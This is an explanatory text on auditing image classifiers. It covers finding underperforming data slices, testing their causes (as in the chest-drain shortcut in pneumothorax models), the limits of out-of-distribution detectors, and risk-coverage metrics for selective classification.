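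An accuracy gap between two groups doesn't always come from the attribute that defines them. Suppose a model detects 90% of large tumours and 60% of small ones, in men and women alike. If 80% of the men's tumours are large but only 50% of the women's are, the model will detect 84% of tumours in men and 75% in women, purely because of the difference in tumour size. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels.

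### Measuring a small slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, define an underperforming slice by comparing it with everything outside it:

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

The evaluator chooses ε, the smallest gap that matters for the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 percentage points. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares the slice with the whole dataset rather than with the remaining data, which can change whether a large slice meets the threshold. If half the images have 80% accuracy and the other half 92%, the weaker half is 12 points below the rest but only 6 below the overall figure of 86%.

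Both definitions refer to the true accuracy, which a small slice can only estimate roughly. Suppose the park has 20 photographs taken in fog and the model gets 12 right. With *p* for the observed accuracy, *n* for the number of photographs and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%. If the model gets 90% of several thousand other photographs right, it is very probably worse in fog, but the gap could be from 12 to 51 percentage points. For the 38 subtle hip fractures, the interval is about 76% to 96%, which only just excludes the overall rate of 98.1%.

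### Searching many slices

The interval is valid only if the park decided to look at fog before it saw the results. If it tests 40 independent attributes that are unrelated to the model's errors, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give a real example from a language model, but the same statistics apply to images. They split a set of questions in two and searched one part for properties linked to errors, such as the length of the text. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap in error rates of at least 10 points. Only one passed an ordinary significance test, and its gap fell from 36 points to 5 on the questions they had held back.

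A search favours slices that were unlucky as well as slices that are really weak, and the bad luck won't recur in new data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes the test stricter to allow for this. It ranks the *L* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* at which

p-value ≤ q × r / L

The procedure then accepts the first *r* findings. The evaluator sets *q*, the share of accepted findings that may be false on average. With 34 candidates and *q* = 0.10, if only one finding is strong, its p-value must be at most 0.0029. The property with the 36-point gap had a p-value of 0.008, so it was not accepted.

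As a second check, the park should set some photographs aside before the search, keeping each burst on one side of the split, and use them only to test the slices that the search finds. To test the two checks together, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors at random 50,000 times, so that any pattern had to be false. With 41 candidates, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepted at least one candidate in 4.6% of the shuffles. Adding the check on held-out questions reduced this to 1.4%.

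Strict checks also miss real weaknesses. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of 115 to 160 questions with one true gap of 15 points, and their method, JANUS, confirmed the gap less than 10% of the time. The gap had to reach about 36 points, or 46 in the smallest audit, before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations. If a suspected slice fails confirmation in a small test, the park should collect more photographs before ruling it out.

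### How Domino finds slices

Somebody still has to suggest the slices. Domino, the algorithm that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in three steps:

1. Embed. A separate network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, which gives a picture and a fitting phrase similar embeddings.
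2. Cluster. Domino sorts the images into groups according to their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's answers.
3. Describe. Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common label, and finds the phrase that best matches the remainder. If a group shows bobcats in snow, subtracting the average bobcat should leave something close to "snow".

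The second step assumes that every image comes from one of several groups, and it searches for the groups that make the whole dataset most probable. For one image, the quantity to maximise is

Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embedding | group j) × [P(label | group j) × P(answer | group j)]^γ

The exponent γ controls how much the model's errors count in forming the groups. Suppose the model misclassifies a photograph of a bobcat as a coyote, and the photograph's embedding fits two equally large groups of bobcats equally well. The model predicts "coyote" for 80% of group A and 10% of group B. With γ = 0, the photograph is equally likely to belong to either group. With γ = 1, it is eight times as likely to belong to A as to B, and with γ = 2, 64 times as likely. A high γ therefore produces groups of pictures that share a mistake but may look less alike.

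To test Domino on models with known weaknesses, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one slice on which that model did badly. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was the best result in 2022 and 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

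With trained models, CLIP embeddings did no better than those from a network trained on images alone, but both beat the tested model's own internal features by nearly 15 points in precision at 10. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten images most typical of a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. The tested model's features were much more competitive when the weakness came from a misleading attribute, presumably because a model that relies on an attribute has to represent it.

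### One kind of cluster, three causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues created three types of weak slice:

| Type | How they created it | Underlying problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | One sub-category made up only 1–10% of its class | Missing coverage in the training data |
| Correlated | The label went together with another attribute, with a correlation of 0.2–0.8 | The model learned a shortcut |
| Noisily labelled | 1–30% of the labels in one sub-category were wrong | Bad labels |

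Gaps in the training data, spurious associations learned by the model, and labelling errors can all produce a group of similar images with a high error rate. If Domino returns a cluster described as "snow", the training data may contain few snowy photographs, the model may have learned to associate snow with coyotes, or the staff may have mislabelled the snowy pictures.

An evaluator can't identify the type of failure from the size of the slice. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that separates normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. Only 11% of the images showed metal hardware such as screws, but the AUROC for these was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease was much more common, at 43%, but its AUROC was only 0.76. That low score could be due to the original labels, which marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, or to the subtle signs of the disease.

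For correlated slices, a very simple method did better than Domino's clustering. It groups images by correct label and model prediction, so all the bobcats misclassified as coyotes end up together. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut might start with this method.

### Do people draw the right conclusion?

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students tried to do this for a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. They saw 40 clusters from two slice-discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. Three students looked at each of the 60 groups, and each student wrote down the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on, which gave 180 hypotheses.

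Johnson and colleagues then looked for pictures that matched each description, whether the model had got them right or wrong. They found enough pictures to test 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching pictures was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
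|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both algorithms' groups contained significantly more matching pictures than the random errors did, but only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the testable hypotheses were wrong, and a developer who acted on one of those might spend months collecting pictures the model already handles well.

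Researchers had often judged slice discovery by coherence, meaning how well one description fits the pictures in a slice. In this study, coherence had almost no correlation with correctness (0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' slices.

Slice discovery algorithms look for errors, so they can produce a slice whose description also fits many images the model gets right. Suppose 200 photographs show a train under a bridge, and the model detects the train in 180 of them. An algorithm may gather the 20 failures into one slice. "Trains under bridges" describes every picture in the slice, but the model is 90% accurate on such pictures. To test the description, the evaluator has to include the 180 successes.

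The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% they gave three different explanations. Having several people describe a slice independently is an easy way to check whether its meaning is obvious, but they still need to test any explanation they agree on.

### CB-SLICE and GH-ESD

Newer methods are designed to connect the description more closely to the model's mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named features, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then calculate the label from those predictions alone. It finds the features that most affect the wrong answers and groups the misclassified images into clusters by their predicted features. It then describes each cluster by the features that contribute most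 to images being assigned to it.

Checking the model's feature predictions can separate two explanations that look the same in Domino's output. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, one cluster contained pictures in which the model had misread a 3 as a 2, so its feature predictions were wrong. In another cluster, the model read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. In the training data, 90% of the pictures with two 1s were red, but the pictures in this cluster were not. Konforti and colleagues take correct feature predictions with a wrong final answer as a sign that the combination of features was rare in the training data.

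On four tests with known weaknesses, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 0.83 to 1.00 for one type of concept model, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. However, CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model and labels for all the relevant features. If nobody labelled "snow", it can't name snow as the cause. It also clusters only misclassified images, so an evaluator has to measure accuracy on the whole group separately.

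*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with hypotheses instead of clusters. It is for tasks such as object detection, in which a model may find one bicycle in a picture and miss another. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

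The researchers had people define 42 weak slices in public image collections, half of them for object detection. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor, HiBug2. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices and HiBug2 proposed 3,666. An AI judge rated 74% of GH-ESD's slices as related to a known weakness, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The trend test rejected "very distant cars", where errors followed no consistent pattern.

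This benchmark is easier than a real audit in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with correct answers everywhere outside the 42 slices, leaving no scattered errors to mislead the search. GH-ESD keeps the steepest trend it finds in any stretch of the data, sometimes based on as few as five objects, so the trend can easily arise by chance. Another version of the test, which requires a statistically significant correlation, performed about as well and remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. No method of this kind can find a weakness that the test images hardly cover.

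Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Domino had a precision at 10 of 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but only 0.53 to 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' tests. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rarer, which may have made the slices harder to find.

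### From slice to cause

Once evaluators have a candidate slice, they can look for its cause in five steps:

1. Count similar images in the training data. If there are hardly any, missing coverage is a likely cause.
2. Check the labels, both in the slice and in a comparison group.
3. Check whether the images are in scope.
4. Test a fresh sample that played no part in finding the slice.
5. Change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change.

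The best-known example involves pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a large public collection. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The same pattern appeared with simple clustering, where 17% of cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one.

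Missing coverage doesn't look like the main cause. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used drain labels for 3,543 pneumothorax cases from the same collection. About 50% of the men and 43% of the women had drains, so the collection has plenty of cases without one. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. Their AUROCs suggest a lower share. If they compared cases with and without drains against the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be a weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, and 0.87 would mean that about 59% had drains. Before relying on a count, an evaluator would want radiologists to recheck a sample. Retraining with more cases without drains would test the role of coverage directly.

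The labels also need checking because they came from radiology reports and nobody verified them image by image. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, some images taken after treatment still carry a positive label. In these images, the lung may have already re-expanded while the drain is still in place, so a model that reacts to drains can be marked correct when it is wrong. Correcting these labels could lower the score for cases with drains. The SIIM-ACR collection has more reliable labels because a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

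Whether cases without drains are in scope depends on how the hospital intends to use the model. If the model is meant to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet, these cases matter most, since patients with drains are already receiving treatment. Missing cases without drains is then a serious model failure, and an overall AUROC of 0.87 makes the model look more useful than it is. If the hospital wants only to monitor patients who already have drains, the weak slice is out of scope.

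*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the chest-drain result, but it used the same collection, so it doesn't count as a fresh sample for the fourth step. Olesen and colleagues also trained models on a second collection, CheXpert. In both collections, the models gave X-rays with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax for both men and women.

A good fresh sample contains all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax in equal numbers. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses test sets like this, but with only 100 images each, or 25 per combination. If a model gets 20 of 25 right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 61% to 91%, so a real audit would need more images.

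Olesen and colleagues also show how a slice chosen in advance can suggest the wrong cause. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women, and some researchers had looked for a biological explanation. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had drains, compared with 14.7% of women. When Olesen and colleagues gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. Other illnesses may still account for some of the difference.

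None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that collapsed lungs without drains are harder to see, for instance because doctors leave the smallest ones to heal by themselves. To rule that out, an evaluator has to change the feature within the same image. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) did this with an image generator, marking the collapsed area to be replaced with healthy lung and the drain to be left alone. This produced 628 X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung, whereas the real test set had only 16.

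They tested two models on these images:

| Model | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a collection in which drains nearly always accompany pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on another collection to outline the pneumothorax as well | 93.7% | 81.7% |

After the researchers removed the pneumothorax from the X-rays, the first model still reported one in about four out of five, which is strong evidence that it relied on the drain. The second model is a check on the editing, because it should have failed too if the generator had left traces that made any model report a pneumothorax. Its 12-point drop could come from a slight reliance on drains or from some poor edits.

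This experiment used a different model than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, and it produced false alarms instead of missed cases. To test the original slice, an evaluator could take X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a drain, edit out only the drain, and count how many cases the model misses. If the model still finds nearly all of them, the drains aren't the explanation, and the evaluator should look at how visible the untreated cases are.

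People should inspect the edited images before blaming the model. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers judged 240 edits from each of several programs without knowing which program made them. They accepted 82.1% of RadEdit's edits and 93.3% of those from the paper's own editor. For other suspected causes, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a generator that changes an attribute such as the scanner type while trying to preserve the patient's anatomy.

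## What detector scores can and cannot tell an evaluator

An OOD detector scores every photograph automatically and needs no labels for the new ones, so it takes less work than relabelling photographs, retraining models or editing images. But its scores depend on much more than where a photograph came from, which makes it unreliable to blame unusual inputs for the mistakes it flags and the model for the rest.

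### Two families of detector

Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's own output. The simplest takes the highest softmax probability over the labels *c* and flags the picture if it is low:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

The maximum logit detector skips the softmax step and uses the highest raw score, with *z* for the logits:

s(x) = max_c z_c(x)

The two can disagree:

| Logits for ape and bear | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit |
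|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 95% | 4 |
| −6 and −9 | 95% | −6 |
| 8 and 7.5 | 62% | 8 |

The maximum logit, unlike softmax, distinguishes the top two rows. But the picture in the bottom row has the best maximum-logit score, even though the classifier barely favors one class over another.

Feature-based detectors look at an earlier stage, where the network has turned the picture into a list of numbers, *h*. The Mahalanobis detector calculates the average list μ for each category in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. It then finds the distance to the nearest category:

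d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The detector flags pictures with a large distance. If the features are uncorrelated, Σ⁻¹ divides each squared difference by that feature's variance. A difference of 2 adds 4/4 = 1 to the distance if the feature's variance is 4, but 4/0.25 = 16 if the variance is 0.25. The detector therefore gives little weight to differences in features that vary a lot among familiar pictures.

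### Unsure, unusual or out of distribution

Li and colleagues argue that neither family of detectors measures what it is supposed to, which is whether an image comes from a different population. Low confidence means the model is unsure which known label to choose, and a large feature distance means the image produced unusual features.

Their network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks shows the difference. It classified those three categories with 95% accuracy, but the AUROC for spotting dogs was only 0.537. Nothing in its training rewarded features that distinguish cats from dogs. Its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely, so the Mahalanobis detector had almost no basis for telling them apart. Confidence-based detectors have the same problem because the network calculates its logits from those features.

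To see how far this limits larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from four networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both ImageNet and OOD pictures, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even so, it couldn't fully separate held-out pictures from the two groups on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error that no feature-based detector can remove. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate pictures that a linear one can't.

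The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the oracle, largely because it uses some features that don't help distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. When the researchers restricted it to the combinations of features that worked best for a particular OOD set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made one network worse at detecting pictures of textures and plants. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar pictures will arrive can't choose the right features for detecting them.

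A classifier can give low confidence to in-distribution pictures and high confidence to out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Many ImageNet pictures have several valid labels, so a good classifier should give them low confidence. Confidence-based detectors separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, which have no correct ImageNet label, the detectors did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures as in-distribution also accepted over 60% of OOD pictures on average.

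Suppose the wildlife park's detector flags 5% of photographs of listed animals, the ones the model has labels for, and 40% of photographs of unlisted animals. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show unlisted animals, it flags 40 of those and 45 of the other 900. If only 10 show unlisted animals, it flags 4 of those and about 50 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten flagged photographs show listed animals.

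### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues added an "other" label to a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of that label. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. It improved detection of most unseen categories but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of known categories.

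Results improve slowly as models get larger. The largest network tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had over 5% of the error considered unavoidable on ImageNet-OOD.

Another approach is to model the training pictures and flag any picture to which the model assigns a low probability. Even a perfect model may not make the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high numbers gives 0.92, because very low numbers are nearly always familiar. But the developer can't know that without knowing how the unfamiliar inputs differ.

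Some methods try to separate uncertainty due to an ambiguous picture from uncertainty due to the model's limited training, which would come close to the diagnosis an evaluator wants if it worked. But uncertainty due to limited training shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar objects can still appear. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, detection based on this approach got worse with more training data. Jaeger and colleagues compared measures designed for the two kinds of uncertainty and found that the one for limited training had no advantage on shifted data. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that this separation gives no stable signal when the data changes.

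### Where detectors still help

Li and colleagues show that nobody can count on a detector to catch every kind of unfamiliar input. An operator may only need to catch certain kinds, and some of those are easy to detect. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) trained each network on one of five image collections (dogs, plants, food, birds or cars), then tested whether detectors flagged images from the other four. With networks pre-trained on ImageNet, every detector came close to a perfect AUROC, so a dog-breed app can probably reject a photograph of a sofa.

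New categories that resemble the known ones were harder to detect. When a pre-trained network was trained on 20 dog breeds and tested with five unseen ones, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.787 and 0.658 for two versions of the Mahalanobis detector. Without pre-training, the softmax detector's AUROC was 0.611. Some of the improvement from pre-training may have occurred because ImageNet includes some of the "unseen" breeds. When Techapanurak and Okatani removed the dishes that ImageNet contains from a test on food, pre-training raised the softmax detector's AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.846.

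A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 is still useful for deciding which photographs to look at first. The park could have a ranger start with the lowest-scoring photographs, which should turn up unlisted animals sooner than a random order would. The park would also need a random sample to estimate how common those animals are.

### Finding new categories and finding mistakes

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to test nine detectors on 13 networks, and scored each detector on two tasks. One was to pick out the unseen categories. The other was to pick out wrong answers, which include every unseen picture and every ImageNet picture that the network misclassified. These are the AUROCs for four of the detectors:

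| Detector | Unseen categories | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM (combines features and logits) | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.659 |

The maximum logit is slightly better than softmax at finding unseen categories but worse at finding wrong answers. This is odd, because every picture of an unseen category also counts as a wrong answer.

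The explanation lies in the known pictures that the network gets wrong. Let *R* stand for known pictures classified correctly, *W* for known pictures classified wrongly and *U* for unseen categories. Write A(R, U) for the chance that a random picture from *R* scores as more familiar than one from *U*, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

AUROC for unseen categories = a × A(R, U) + (1 − a) × A(W, U)

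AUROC for wrong answers = b × A(R, W) + (1 − b) × A(R, U)

Here *a* is the classifier's accuracy on known pictures, and *b* is the share of all wrong answers that come from known pictures. A detector that gives higher scores to misclassified known pictures raises A(W, U) and lowers A(R, W). It gets better at the first task and worse at the second, even if it is no better at telling correctly classified pictures from unseen ones.

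Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit ranked unseen pictures almost the same as softmax did, and correctly classified ones slightly lower. It mainly differed in ranking misclassified ImageNet pictures higher. One likely reason is that a picture with strong evidence for two labels, such as logits of 8 and 7.5, has a high maximum logit but a low softmax probability.

Four pictures are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose softmax ranks them, from most to least familiar, as right, right, unseen, wrong, and the maximum logit ranks them as right, wrong, right, unseen. Switching from softmax to the maximum logit raises the AUROC for unseen categories from 0.67 to 1 but lowers the AUROC for wrong answers, counting the unseen picture as wrong, from 1 to 0.75. Both scores rank the two correctly classified pictures above the unseen one.

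### Reacting to how a picture looks

Detectors also respond strongly to changes that don't affect the label. Yang and colleagues mixed ImageNet-OOD photographs with sketches of known objects and measured how well detectors picked out the unseen categories. The AUROC was 0.464 for softmax, 0.410 for the maximum logit and 0.307 for Mahalanobis. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually scored a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. If a test contains both unseen categories and changes that preserve the label, a flag doesn't show which one caused it.

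Even a small change to an image can affect a detector's score. ViM ranked one photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD pictures. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked it as more familiar than only 61.6% of those pictures.

Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. These networks have no training distribution for an image to fall outside, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred pictures as unfamiliar and to rate noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary ones. Part of a detector's response to blur or noise may therefore have nothing to do with what the network learned, although the experiment doesn't show how much of this effect remains after training.

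### The invisible gorilla

Detectors are better at flagging an unexpected mark when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. Anthony and colleagues named this pattern the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Anthony and colleagues' skin-lesion classifiers rely on reddish lesions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for images with red ink than for those with black ink. Across 3,795 configurations of 40 detectors, they compared marks that resembled a lesion in colour with marks that didn't. On real ink and colour charts, the average AUROC was lower for the dissimilar colours, by 7.1 points among feature-based detectors and 1.5 points among confidence-based ones.

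The images with red marks might also have differed in other ways, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. Most detectors still did better on lesion-coloured charts. A chest X-ray experiment gives stronger evidence that the classifier's task matters. Hearts look bright on X-rays, and the Mahalanobis detector was better at detecting small bright squares than dark ones. When the researchers trained new classifiers on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, the detector became better at detecting dark squares.

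The Mahalanobis formula may explain this, because it gives little weight to features that already vary a lot among ordinary images. In the lesion classifiers, the features that responded most to ink colour tended to be of this kind. Removing five of the most colour-sensitive combinations of features narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar colours.

A detector with a smaller gap isn't necessarily better overall. On colour charts in dissimilar colours, seven of the 17 feature-based detectors had an AUROC above 0.90, while none of the 13 confidence-based detectors exceeded 0.77. These figures are for each detector's best configuration, which a hospital might not know how to choose.

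A detector's score is also a poor predictor of how much an unusual input reduces a classifier's accuracy. Across ink colours, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with how well the Mahalanobis detector detected the ink. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9, yet detectors tended to miss both colours. If a classifier makes many errors on unflagged images, an unusual mark could still be the cause.

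### Outlier labels and failure labels

To score a detector, researchers need to decide which pictures it should have flagged. They can label pictures as outliers if they came from a different population than the training pictures, or as failures if the classifier got them wrong. A blurred ape that the classifier labels correctly is an outlier but not a failure, while a familiar bear that it labels "ape" is a failure but not an outlier.

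Jaeger and colleagues point out that the stated goal of most OOD detection papers is to prevent a classifier's mistakes, but these papers score detectors by outlier labels. This rewards a detector for keeping the misclassified bear. It also makes the result depend on the subjective line that Guérin and colleagues described. Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should score detectors by failure labels if the goal is to prevent mistakes.

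Outlier labels are still the right choice for a park that wants to find out which new species have arrived. Failure labels also depend on the test set being labelled correctly. If the staff mislabel a bobcat that the model classified correctly, the detector's score drops for accepting a correct answer.

Another weakness of the AUROC for failures is that it depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. A training method can improve the detector's AUROC while making the classifier worse, by adding errors that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend a measure that also counts the classifier's accuracy.

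### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system keeps only the answers whose confidence is above a threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the usual definitions of the two quantities involved:

coverage = answers kept / all answers

risk = wrong answers kept / answers kept

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are useful, also lowers risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

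Take five predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, of which those at 0.80 and 0.60 are wrong. Dropping the least confident answer each time gives the curve:

| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong answers kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Each step is 0.2 wide, and its height is the average of the risks at its two ends:

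AURC = 0.2 × (0.325 + 0.292 + 0.167 + 0 + 0) = 0.157

If the two wrong answers had the lowest confidences, the AURC would be 0.09. It couldn't reach zero, because two of the five answers are wrong however well the classifier ranks them.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that the AURC gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. If the wrong answer at 0.80 had the highest confidence instead, the AURC would jump from 0.157 to 0.557, because that one mistake would count at every level of coverage and make up all the risk at the lowest. The paper proposes dividing the wrong answers kept by all answers instead of by the answers kept. With *a* for accuracy and AUROC for the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, the new area is

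AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the five predictions, accuracy is 0.6 and the AUROC is 5/6, which gives 0.12. Moving the mistake to the top raises that value only to 0.20.

### Softmax is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare detectors on blurred and noisy images, unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, images from new places, and unseen categories. No method they tested beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range. They also count a version that averages the softmax over 50 slightly different runs of the network. On wildlife images from new cameras, one network had an AURC of 0.071 with softmax, 0.088 with the maximum logit and 0.170 with Mahalanobis.

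OOD detectors did best on unseen categories very different from the known ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on TinyImageNet, the AURC was 0.185 with Mahalanobis and 0.208 with softmax. An evaluator who tested only on such images would choose Mahalanobis, although it was much worse on the new cameras.

The best-scoring method can also change when a metric combines accuracy with ranking. An earlier paper reported that ConfidNet was better than averaged softmax at ranking mistakes on CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so averaged softmax had the better AURC, at 0.067 compared with 0.073.

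For tests of unseen categories, Jaeger and colleagues recommend first removing the pictures from known categories that the classifier gets wrong. If those pictures stay in, the test either rewards a detector for accepting them or mixes its ability to notice misclassifications with its ability to notice new categories. Removing them would probably eliminate the maximum logit's small advantage on ImageNet-OOD, since that advantage came from misclassified known pictures. Jaeger and colleagues still report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on the remaining pictures. A less accurate classifier gets a worse AURC because more of its known pictures are removed, so unseen categories make up a larger share of the rest.

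Rounding can make softmax look worse at finding mistakes than it is. When a network is very confident, the computer may round many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for finding mistakes was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers but 0.859 with the usual 32-bit ones. Anyone comparing a new detector with softmax should check for this first.

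### Two scores and two thresholds

A system doesn't have to use the same score to reject unfamiliar pictures and doubtful answers. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each picture an OOD score and a confidence score, and accept the answer only if both pass their thresholds. They then calculate

precision = right answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = right answers accepted / all in-distribution pictures

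The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). DS-F1, for "double scoring", is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC extends the AURC by taking the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage. It counts accepted OOD pictures as mistakes and measures coverage on in-distribution pictures only.

On ImageNet, adding a Mahalanobis score to softmax lowered the AURC by 21%, from 0.098 to 0.077, when the unseen categories were far from the known ones. For near categories, it fell by only 6%, from 0.241 to 0.226. The true improvement on near categories may be larger, because most of those test images came from the "Hard" set, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from known categories. The F1 score hardly changed in either case.

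The two-threshold search could not do worse than a single threshold, because it could set one of its thresholds so low that it rejected nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues ran a more convincing test in which they chose the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-100 pictures mixed with CIFAR-10 pictures, and then applied them to new CIFAR-100 pictures mixed with handwritten digits. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.244 for confidence alone and 0.249 for the OOD score alone. The best thresholds for the new mixture would have given 0.319, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than adding the second score.

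### One score for deployment, several for diagnosis

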